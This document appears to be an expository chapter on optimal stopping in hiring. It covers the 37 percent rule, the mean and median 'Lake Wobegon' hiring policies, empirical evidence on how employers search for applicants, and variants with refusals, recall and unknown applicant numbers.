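In an experiment by Bugbee and Gonzalez, some participants received no feedback after each choice, some learned only whether they had found the best box, and some also learned which box was best and how much it contained. The table compares the three groups with the 37 percent rule for ten applicants and with simulated players who used the falling benchmarks.

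| Player | Chose the best of ten | Average number of boxes opened |
|---|---|---|
| People with no feedback | 36% | 3.8 |
| People told only whether they were right | 41% | 4.4 |
| People also shown the best box | 46% | 5.0 |
| 37 percent rule | 40% | 7.0 |
| Falling benchmarks | 58% | just under 6 |

Without feedback, people did slightly worse than the 37 percent rule, even though they could see the scores, which the rule ignores. They also stopped too soon about as often at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how fast they improved, so there is better evidence that feedback helps than that it makes people learn faster.

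Seeing missed options can help even when the next search is quite different. In the experiments reported in *Postdecision search in repeated and variable environments*, the options changed so much between searches that people could not use options from one search in the next. People who saw what they had missed still did better, and they looked at more options before setting a benchmark.

Managers get slow and usually poor feedback on their hiring decisions. They may need a year to find out how good a new employee is, and they rarely hear how the rejected applicants did elsewhere. Someone who hires once a year would need ten years to get as much practice as the players got in ten games, and by then the labour market might have changed.

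Ten hires would also be too few to judge a policy by its results. Suppose two employers each run ten searches with 15 applicants per search, one following the 37 percent rule and the other using the falling benchmarks. There is about a 23 percent chance that the first will hire the best applicant at least as often as the second, so even a manager who knew the outcome of every search could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

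Learning the distribution is easier because it does not require knowing how each hire turned out. A manager decides whether to interview the next applicant before knowing that person's score, so over many searches the people interviewed are a fair sample of those who apply. At about nine interviews per search, two searches with 15 applicants each would produce about 18 scores. If the manager records those scores and uses them to set the benchmarks, the chance of hiring the best of the next 15 applicants would rise from 39 percent to about 50 percent.

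## A growing firm that compares applicants with its staff

A growing firm fills one post after another and already knows how good its employees are. It can compare each applicant with them, even without records of the people it rejected or a published table of scores.

Norvig (2006), then director of research at Google, wrote in *Hiring* that the company hired only people above the mean of its current employees. He called this the Lake Wobegon strategy, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Two years later, *The Hiring Problem and Lake Wobegon Strategies*, by Broder, Kirsch and colleagues, worked out what happens to a firm that keeps hiring this way, and named this question the hiring problem.

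### What changes from the secretary problem

Three of Ferguson's six conditions no longer hold. The firm has many posts to fill instead of one, has no fixed number of applicants, and does not count hiring anyone but the very best as a failure. Applicants still come in random order, and the firm still cannot go back to anyone it rejected.

The firm wants to grow quickly and to raise the average quality of its staff, but these aims conflict. The problem therefore has no optimal solution, as Janson (2018) points out in *The Hiring Problem with Rank-Based Strategies*. Researchers can only work out how fast the firm grows and how good its staff become under each policy.

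Broder and colleagues give every applicant a percentile as a score and start the firm with one employee. They analyse two main policies:

- **Mean policy:** hire anyone who scores above the average of the current staff.
- **Median policy:** hire anyone who scores above the middle-ranked employee. The firm updates this benchmark only when it has an odd number of employees, so it makes two hires at each level.

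They compare these with a best-only policy, under which an applicant must beat every current employee. The best-only and median policies need only relative ranks, as condition 4 requires, while the mean policy needs scores.

The table shows three firms that each start with one employee at the 50th percentile and interview the same 12 invented applicants. Each cell gives the benchmark and the decision.

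| Interview | Score | Mean policy | Median policy | Best-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 50, rejects | 50, rejects | 50, rejects |
| 2 | 62 | 50, **hires** | 50, **hires** | 50, **hires** |
| 3 | 12 | 56, rejects | 50, rejects | 62, rejects |
| 4 | 74 | 56, **hires** | 50, **hires** | 62, **hires** |
| 5 | 55 | 62, rejects | 62, rejects | 74, rejects |
| 6 | 90 | 62, **hires** | 62, **hires** | 74, **hires** |
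| 7 | 20 | 69, rejects | 62, rejects | 90, rejects |
| 8 | 66 | 69, rejects | 62, **hires** | 90, rejects |
| 9 | 71 | 69, **hires** | 66, **hires** | 90, rejects |
| 10 | 5 | 69, rejects | 66, rejects | 90, rejects |
| 11 | 83 | 69, **hires** | 66, **hires** | 90, rejects |
| 12 | 94 | 72, **hires** | 71, **hires** | 90, **hires** |

The mean policy leaves the firm with seven employees who average 74.9, and the median policy with eight who average 73.8. The best-only firm has five who average 74.0. Its strictness has not yet given it the highest average, because the first employee's 50 lowers the average more in a smaller firm.

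### How fast the standard rises

Under the mean policy, every new hire scores above the average and so raises it. Let G be the gap between the staff's average score and the top of the scale, as a fraction of the whole scale. The next person hired is equally likely to be anywhere in that gap, so their own distance from the top averages G/2. If the firm has m employees before the hire, the new gap averages:

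(mG + G/2)/(m + 1) = G × (1 − 1/(2(m + 1)))

The first hire therefore closes a quarter of the remaining gap on average, the second a sixth and the third an eighth. If the gap starts at g, it averages about 1.13g/√n after n hires. A firm has to become four times as large to halve the average gap.

When the gap is G, each hire takes 1/G interviews on average, so hiring slows as the staff improve. Broder and colleagues show that the total number of interviews needed to reach n employees grows in proportion to n^(3/2). A firm four times as large will therefore have needed about eight times as many interviews in total.

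The median policy has a simpler formula. With 2k + 1 employees, k of them are above the median. After two more hires, k + 2 people are above the old median, and the lowest of them becomes the new one. Those k + 2 scores are independent and equally likely to be anywhere in the old gap, so the new gap averages (k + 2)/(k + 3) of the old. Multiplying these fractions gives an average gap of 2g/(k + 2), and reaching 2k + 1 employees takes k(k + 1)/g interviews on average. Doubling the size of a large firm roughly halves the gap and takes four times as many interviews.

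The next table applies the formulas to a firm that starts with one employee at the 50th percentile.

| Hires made | Average score, mean policy | Interviews, mean policy | Average score, median policy | Interviews, median policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.8 | 5 | 66.7 | 4 |
| 8 | 81.5 | 32 | 80.2 | 40 |
| 32 | 90.2 | 238 | 91.1 | 544 |
| 256 | 96.5 | 5,261 | 98.1 | 33,024 |
| 1,024 | 98.2 | 41,986 | 99.4 | 525,312 |

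The median policy starts out more lenient, but once a firm has more than about 20 people, it leads to better staff and much slower growth. By then the early employees are far weaker than the recent ones and pull the mean down. The median depends only on how many weak employees there are, so it rises faster.

Few firms could hold 5,261 interviews to make 256 hires, but they may not have to. Broder and colleagues suggest that weak applicants may stop applying as the standard rises, or that the firm may screen them out by résumé. If the only people who still apply are no further from the top than three times the current gap, the firm needs an average of three interviews per hire, and the quality of its staff rises exactly as before.

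### What the firm gives up by not knowing the distribution

A firm that knew the distribution could instead set a fixed benchmark, like the employer who pays for each interview. With a benchmark at the 93rd percentile, 256 hires would average 96.5 after only about 3,700 interviews. But the firm would need 14 interviews on average, instead of two, to make its first hire, and its standard would never rise. Comparing applicants with staff lets a small firm grow quickly and become stricter later.

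Krieger, Pollak and Samuel-Cahn (2008) point out in *Beat the Mean* that the mean policy also works without any knowledge of the distribution of scores, although the firm's growth still depends on that distribution. They show that the number of interviews needed to make k hires is proportional to k² for exponential scores, instead of k^(3/2) for uniform scores. With exponential scores, a few exceptional employees can raise the mean well above what most good applicants reach. A firm that averages percentiles will therefore grow faster than one that averages raw scores with a long upper tail, such as monthly sales.

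### The best or the worst employee as the benchmark

Under the best-only policy, each hire halves the remaining gap on average, so quality rises quickly. But hires soon become rare. The i-th applicant has a 1/i chance of being the best so far, and Archibald and Martínez note in *The Hiring Problem and Permutations* that adding up these chances gives about ln n hires from n applicants. A firm that starts with an employee at the 50th percentile makes about seven hires in its first 1,000 interviews and about 14 in its first million. Under the median policy, it would have nearly 60 employees after 1,000 interviews.

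The average wait for the second hire is infinite. If the first hire is at the 99th percentile, the second takes 100 interviews on average, and if the first is at the 99.9th, the second takes 1,000. A wait ten times as long is a tenth as likely, so each tenfold step adds the same amount to the average, and the total has no limit.

The 37 percent rule uses the same test after its look phase. With 100 applicants, on average only about one person seen after the look phase is better than everyone before them. That suits an employer with one post but gives a growing firm far too few hires.

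At the other extreme, Norvig describes firms in the dot-com boom that justified a hire by saying the candidate was clearly better than at least one current employee. Norvig simulated this policy with 1,000 candidates and ten initial employees, who averaged 75 and scored at least 65. The staff average fell steeply because interview scores were off by up to 15 points, and each weak applicant hired by mistake could lower the benchmark for the next. With perfectly accurate interviews, the average would have risen towards 82.5, since every hire would have scored between 65 and 100.

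### Letting one employee decide

*Hiring Strategies* (Krapivsky, 2024) adds a policy in which the firm picks an employee at random to interview each applicant and hires anyone who is better than the interviewer. A new hire can then lower the staff average if the interviewer is weak. In a stricter version, the applicant must be better than every member of a randomly chosen committee.

Krapivsky's firms start by hiring the first applicant, whatever that person's score. The table gives two of the results for uniform scores.

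| Applicant must beat | Average score of the first three employees | Chance of hiring all of the first five applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Every employee | 70.8 | 0.8% |
| A committee of two | 70.8 | 1.9% |
| The mean of the staff | 68.8 | 5.8% |
| One random employee | 67.6 | 6.3% |

With a single interviewer, Krapivsky expects the gap to shrink at the same 1/√n rate as under the mean policy, but has not proved it. If scores are exponentially distributed, the single-interviewer and mean policies give exactly the same average score at every firm size. A firm that has no scores for its staff could therefore get similar results by asking one employee whether the applicant is better than they are, provided the employee answers honestly.

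Krapivsky also estimates that, under the mean policy, the best employee in a firm of 100 is about 0.2 points from the top of the scale, compared with 5.6 points for the average employee. The estimate relies on an approximation, and Krapivsky trusts the rate of improvement more than the exact figures.

### Why there is no look phase

Each of these firms hires the first applicant who is better than its initial employee. It learns about the applicants from the people it hires, and doesn't reject anyone just to gather information.

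Under the median and best-only policies, comparing applicants with the staff is the same as comparing them with everyone who has ever applied. Janson explains that the benchmark never falls, so any past applicant who would reach it today also reached it when they applied and was hired. *Select Sets* (Krieger, Pollak and Samuel-Cahn, 2007) shows that under the median policy, at least half the staff are the best applicants so far. In a firm of 101 people that began by hiring its first applicant, the top 51 employees are the 51 best people it has ever interviewed.

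An employer who has one post to fill and knows the distribution of applicant quality lowers the benchmark as fewer applicants remain. A growing firm can raise its benchmark because it has no last applicant.

The growing firm also never misses the best applicant. Anyone better than the initial employee and all earlier applicants is above the staff's mean and median and better than any interviewer, so the firm always hires them. An employer with one post can't do this because hiring an early leader ends the search.

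### How the first hires shape the firm

The quality of the first employee affects the firm at every later size. If that person is at the 75th percentile instead of the 50th, the initial gap to the 100th percentile is half as large. By Broder and colleagues' formulas, the average gap is then also half as large after any number of hires, but the firm needs twice as many interviews. After 256 hires under the mean policy, the staff would average the 98.2nd percentile instead of the 96.5th, and the hiring would take about 10,500 interviews instead of 5,261.

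The next few hires matter too. Under the mean policy, the first hire can close at most half of the gap, and the hundredth at most about 1 percent. Later hires are therefore too small a part of the firm to cancel out early good or bad luck. In Broder and colleagues' simulations, the median policy was even more sensitive to the first few hires than the mean policy.

Janson proves that this luck never averages out under the median policy. Suppose many firms each start by hiring their first applicant and then interview 10,000 people from the same population. By Janson's formula, about a quarter of them will have more than 235 employees and another quarter fewer than 107. Once each has interviewed a million people, both figures will be ten times as large. The larger firms tend to be those whose weaker early hires kept the benchmark low.

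Under the best-only policy, the first hires have almost no effect on how many people the firm eventually employs, because one outstanding applicant can completely replace the old benchmark.

A firm can also undo some of its early mistakes by dismissing its weakest employees. In the example with 12 applicants, the firm using the mean policy could raise its benchmark from 74.9 to 79.0 by dismissing its first employee. It would then need an average of 4.8 interviews to make its next hire, instead of 4.0.

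## How real vacancies depart from the model

The employers in the earlier cases differ in what they know and want, but all of them must hire or reject each applicant on the spot. An employer who can interview everyone before choosing has no stopping problem, and so doesn't need a look phase or a falling benchmark. Economists have been trying since the early 1990s to find out how many employers are in that position.

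### Evidence on how employers hire

An employer who judges applicants one at a time should make most hires while applications are still coming in. *Vacancies and the Recruitment of New Employees* (van Ours and Ridder, 1992) found instead that, in Dutch data, most applications arrived in the first few weeks after an employer announced a vacancy, but employers made most of their hires later, when hardly anyone was still applying. The paper concludes that employers fill almost all vacancies from a pool of applicants that forms soon after the announcement.

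Abbring and van Ours (1993), in *Sequential or Nonsequential Employers' Search?*, tested this idea without any data on applications. They knew how long it took to fill 501 single-person vacancies that employers had reported to five Dutch public employment offices in early 1988. These employers also made few hires in the first weeks, but another possible reason was that an office needed time to find suitable people on its register, who then visited the employer one at a time until one was good enough.

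Abbring and van Ours therefore split each vacancy into an opening period, in which the employer hires nobody, and a second period that ends with a hire. They then looked at how long each period lasted in occupations and regions with more unemployed people per vacancy. If employers choose from a pool, more job seekers should fill the pool faster and shorten the opening period. If employers judge people one at a time, more job seekers should shorten the second period.

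| Effect of twice as many unemployed people per vacancy | Opening period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if employers choose from a pool | shorter | no change |
| Expected if employers judge applicants one at a time | no change | shorter |
| Estimated | about a third shorter | about 4 percent shorter, which could be chance |

The result supports the view that employers gather a pool of applicants and then choose from it. The opening period averaged half a week and the second period three and a half weeks, so employers spent most of the time choosing. But the test assumes that a large pool takes no longer to sort through than a small one. If large pools slow employers down, the delay could hide faster hiring by employers who judge applicants one at a time.

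A German survey avoids this problem by asking employers directly. *Sequential versus non-sequential search among German employers* (Gürtzgen and Moczall, 2020) reports that employers made about 75 percent of hires by forming a pool and choosing the most suitable person. In the other cases, they hired the first suitable applicant, which is a benchmark policy like Simon's satisficing rather than the 37 percent rule.

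Judging applicants one at a time saved these employers little time. According to the study's 2019 discussion paper, those who used a pool collected applications for 18 days on average and then took 45 days to choose. The others received their first application after about a day but took another 57 days to find someone suitable. The comparison is rough because large employers and those filling highly skilled posts were more likely to use a pool.

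Whether employers judge applicants one at a time, as the model assumes, may also depend on how they find them. In *Firm recruitment behaviour* (2013), van Ommeren and Russo compared the number of applicants Dutch employers rejected with the number they hired. An employer who judges people one at a time should reject about twice as many in filling two posts as in filling one. The data contradicted this for vacancies filled through advertisements or employment agencies, about 45 percent of all filled vacancies. For most other methods, including social networks, the data were consistent with one-at-a-time hiring but did not prove it.

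The largest data set comes from Dice.com, an American website for technical jobs. In *Application Flows*, Davis and Samaniego de la Parra (2024) linked 125 million applications to 7.5 million postings from 2012 to 2017. Half the postings for single positions were open for a week or less, and the average was 9.4 days. Vacancies for comparable jobs lasted more than four times as long in a government survey, so employers must do most of their choosing after they stop taking applications. But recruitment and staffing firms placed two thirds of the postings, and they may work differently from companies that hire for themselves.

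None of these studies shows what happens between the closing date and the job offer. An employer with 30 applications might schedule six interviews over three weeks and make an offer to the fourth person without seeing the last two. That employer faces a stopping problem, but it differs from the one in Ferguson's list because the first three people may still be available and the fourth may say no.

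### When applicants can refuse

In 1975, M. H. Smith solved a version of the secretary problem in which each applicant accepts an offer with probability q, and the employer keeps searching after a refusal.

Let s be the share of applicants in the look phase. After it, the employer makes an offer to everyone who is the best so far until someone accepts. Under the 37 percent rule's assumptions, the chance that the post is still open after a share t of the applicants is s/t. When only a fraction q of offers lead to a hire, this chance rises to (s/t)^q. The best applicant is equally likely to come at any time and accepts with probability q, so in a long search the success probability is:

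q × ∫ (s/t)^q dt = (q/(1 − q)) × (s^q − s)

If each applicant would accept an offer with probability q, the employer does best to reject the first q^(1/(1−q)) of applicants, and the probability of success equals that same fraction. If half of all offers fail, the employer should reject only the first 25 percent of applicants, and succeeds 25 percent of the time.

| Chance that an applicant accepts | Best look phase, and its success probability | Success probability with a look phase of 37 percent |
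|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
| 25% | 15.7% | 13.7% |

The look phase shrinks when candidates can refuse, because an employer who may need to make several offers has to start earlier. If half of all offers fail, keeping the 37 percent look phase lowers the chance of hiring the best candidate by only about one percentage point. The refusals lower that chance far more.

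Ernest Davis (2017), in *Lousy advice to the love-lorn*, points out that refusals also make the goal ambiguous, since the best applicant may not be the best one who would accept. An employer who wants the best willing applicant, and can find out at each interview whether the applicant would accept, can still use the original rule by ignoring everyone who is unwilling. The first 37 percent of all applicants will contain about 37 percent of the willing ones, and the employer hires the best willing applicant 37 percent of the time.

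### Going back to an earlier applicant

The possibility of recall has the opposite effect, because an employer loses less by waiting. Suppose applicants always accept an offer made at the interview but accept a later one with probability p, however long the delay. The employer should then hire the first applicant after the look phase who is better than everyone before. If there is none, the employer should make an offer at the end to the best person from the look phase.

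The usual formula for a long search gives the first part of the success probability, −s log s. The best applicant is in the look phase with probability s and agrees to come back with probability p, which adds ps. The total is highest when:

s = e^(p−1)

The success probability again equals s. If half of the passed-over applicants would still accept, the look phase is 61 percent of the list and the employer succeeds 61 percent of the time. That is better than the 58 percent achieved by an employer who knows the exact distribution of scores but cannot go back to applicants they passed over. The search is longer, however, with an average of 91 percent of the applicants interviewed, compared with 74 percent under the 37 percent rule.

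Petruccelli's (1982) *Full-Information Best-Choice Problems with Recall of Observations and Uncertainty of Selection* adds recall to the case where the employer knows the distribution of scores. Recall makes the employer more demanding. With the same even chance of getting a passed-over applicant back, in a long search the employer should make an immediate offer only if the expected number of better applicants still to come is below about 0.45, compared with 0.80 without recall.

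The value of going back to an earlier applicant depends on how quickly applicants lose interest. Petruccelli shows that if their chance of accepting never falls, the employer should interview everyone and then make an offer to the best. If it falls by a fixed proportion with each interview, going back can still help in a short search, but the benefit disappears as the list gets longer. The best applicants may also be the first to find other jobs, so an employer can still lose the best one even if it knows that most applicants will wait.

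### An unknown number of applicants

The 37 percent rule requires the employer to know n. In 1973 Ernst Presman and Isaac Sonin replaced it with a random number whose probabilities the employer knows. Zhang and Jaillet (2023), in *Secretary Problems with Random Number of Candidates*, explain their model with one quantity, the chance that interview i takes place and that the person interviewed is the best of all:

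λᵢ = pᵢ/i + pᵢ₊₁/(i + 1) + pᵢ₊₂/(i + 2) + …

Here pₗ is the probability that exactly l people apply. If l people apply, the best of them is equally likely to be in any of the l positions.

If the number of applicants is equally likely to be anything from 1 to some large maximum, the employer's chance of success is s(log s)²/2, where s is the look phase as a share of the maximum. This chance is highest, at 27 percent, when s is 1/e², or 13.5 percent. The best look phase is short because a long one might use up all the applicants.

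In other cases, the best policy has no single cut-off. Suppose 1,000 people will apply if a job site features a posting and 10 will apply if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The employer should reject the first five applicants and be willing to hire at interviews 6 to 10. If an eleventh applicant appears, there must be 1,000, so the employer should reject everyone again until interview 369. This policy succeeds 28 percent of the time. The best policy with a single cut-off, rejecting the first four applicants, succeeds 21 percent of the time. Zhang and Jaillet prove that the best single cut-off always achieves at least 1/e of the highest possible success probability.

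Even the best policy can have a low chance of success. For any upper limit on the number of applicants, some set of probabilities for how many will apply makes hiring the first person the best policy. In that case, it succeeds 19 percent of the time with a limit of 100, and only 13 percent with a limit of 1,000. Records of how many people applied in the past help the employer estimate these probabilities, but halving the shortfall from the best policy takes roughly four times as many past searches.

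### The rule as a rule about time

An employer who does not know how many people will apply can do better if they know what share of applications usually arrives by each day. Suppose each person applies at a random time, independently of the others and of how good they are. F. Thomas Bruss showed in 1984 that the employer should hire no one until the time by which 37 percent of applications usually arrive, then hire the next applicant who is the best so far. With this policy, called the 1/e-law, the employer hires the best applicant at least 1/e (about 37 percent) of the time, whatever the number of applicants.

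We can see why by measuring time as the share of applications that have usually arrived by then. If the look phase ends at time x and the best applicant comes later, at time t, the post is still open with probability x/t if anyone applied earlier, as before, and is certain to be open if nobody did. The probability of success is therefore at least the usual −x log x, which is 1/e when x is 1/e. With that look phase, the employer succeeds 63 percent of the time when there is one applicant and 43 percent when there are two.

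The look phase covers the first 37 percent of expected applications, rather than of the days a posting is open. On Dice.com, 45 percent of applications go to postings less than 48 hours old, and 60 percent to postings less than 96 hours old. If a posting open for ten days follows this pattern, the look phase should end before the second day is over. An employer who waited 3.7 days would have passed over nearly 60 percent of the applicants, which would lower the chance of hiring the best one to about 31 percent in a search with many applicants.

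Of all the results for an unknown number of applicants, this one preserves the 37 percent rule best. Bruss and Rogers showed in 2022 that its policy is not quite optimal. The policy also fails if the strongest people apply first, and it requires the employer to assess each application as it arrives, which few employers who advertise seem to do.

### The dispute over practical use

Brian Christian and Tom Griffiths popularized the 37 percent rule in their 2016 book *Algorithms to Live By*, which presents it as a guide to everyday decisions and describes variants for refusals, recall and known scores. Davis, a computer scientist, replied that real situations almost never come close to meeting the rule's assumptions, and that the rule is especially bad advice about marriage.

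Davis considers some assumptions easy to repair, including the known number of applicants and the ban on returning to rejected ones. The more serious objections are to the goal of getting only the best applicant and to the use of ranks alone. Someone with that goal would never know how well they had done, because they never see the remaining applicants. After a reasonable number of interviews, anyone can recognise an astonishing applicant, but the rule may still require them to reject that person.

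Davis also objects that applicants are choosing among employers. Suppose each applicant is considering 100 employers and follows the 37 percent rule. An employer the applicant meets after the look phase has only about a 2.7 percent chance of being better than every employer in that phase. If preferences on the two sides are unrelated, the refusal formula then gives the employer a look phase of 2.5 percent of the list and an equally small chance of success. Preferences are probably related, but if applicants agree about which employers are best, those employers get most of the acceptances, leaving fewer for the others.

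The best defence of Christian and Griffiths is that nobody has to use the basic rule when a variant fits better. The variants are easy to calculate and can be combined. Suppose half of applicants accept an immediate offer and a quarter would accept a later one. The chance of refusal shortens the best look phase, but the chance of recall lengthens it. Together they make it 44 percent, with a success probability of 33.3 percent. An employer who used a 37 percent look phase and went back to earlier applicants at the end if necessary would succeed 33.1 percent of the time. The 37 percent figure still works here, even though two of the rule's assumptions are badly wrong, because the errors nearly cancel.

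The effects of these departures do not always cancel out. Depending on the case, the best look phase can range from no candidates to the whole list, so an employer who doesn't know which case applies learns little from the 37 percent rule. An employer who does know still needs figures such as the refusal rate, which a company can calculate from its own records but a person looking for a spouse cannot.

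The evidence on vacancies favours Davis on the 37 percent rule, though for a reason Davis treats as minor. Three quarters of German hires came from a pool, where the employer could go back to earlier applicants, and this matters more than any adjustment to the look phase. Christian and Griffiths have a better case where employers hire through personal contacts, since the Dutch data do not rule out one-at-a-time hiring there. But the German employers who judged people one at a time used a benchmark rather than the 37 percent rule.

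### Choosing among finalists

An employer with a pool of applicants still has to decide how large it should be. In the model in van Ours and Ridder's *Vacancy Durations* (1993), employers choose how long to accept applications by weighing a better choice of applicants against the profit they lose while the post is empty. Each added applicant improves the expected best by less. On average, the best of six applicants is at the 86th percentile, the best of 12 at the 92nd and the best of 24 at the 96th. The employer would also have to interview everyone in the pool, which costs money and only partly predicts performance.

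After that, the employer can rank the finalists and offer the job to the best, then to the second if the best refuses. When each finalist accepts with probability one half, the employer hires the best one 50 percent of the time and one of the best two 75 percent of the time. In a long search, an employer who had to decide immediately after each interview would hire the best only 25 percent of the time.

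This advantage lasts only as long as the finalists are willing to wait. If the leading candidate had a 2 percent chance of taking another job each day, they would have a 40 percent chance of still being available after 45 days, the time German employers spent choosing. The delay may be worst when workers are scarce. Employers then take longer to fill vacancies, but Davis and Samaniego de la Parra found that they do not keep postings open longer, so they must spend the extra time screening, interviewing and negotiating.

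Suppose one finalist is left to interview, and the leader, at percentile x (written as a decimal), would accept an offer today. An employer who wants only the best succeeds with probability x by making the offer now. By the next interview, the leader's chance of accepting will have fallen by a fraction d. The last finalist is better with probability 1 − x and would accept with probability q. The employer should therefore wait only if:

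x(1 − d) + q(1 − x) > x

If q is 0.8 and d is 2 percent, the employer should make the offer now only if the leader is above the 97.6th percentile. If a rival employer is interested and d is 20 percent, the benchmark drops to the 80th percentile. If the leader has another offer that expires today, d is 100 percent, so the choice becomes a stopping problem again and the benchmark drops to the 44th percentile. If the last finalist were also certain to accept, the benchmark would be the 50th percentile, which is Gilbert and Mosteller's benchmark with one applicant to come.

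But when one finalist has a deadline, the others may still be available. Suppose the employer wants a high average score and has interviewed four of six finalists. The best is at the 85th percentile and has an offer that expires today. The second best is at the 80th and will wait, as will the two people still to be interviewed. If the employer lets the leader go, the best of the remaining three will average the 83.7th percentile, so hiring the leader now is slightly better. Without the second-best finalist to fall back on, the employer should hire any leader above the 66.7th percentile. If, in addition, the last two needed answers at their interviews, the benchmark would fall to the 62.5th percentile, the same as Moser's with two applicants to come.
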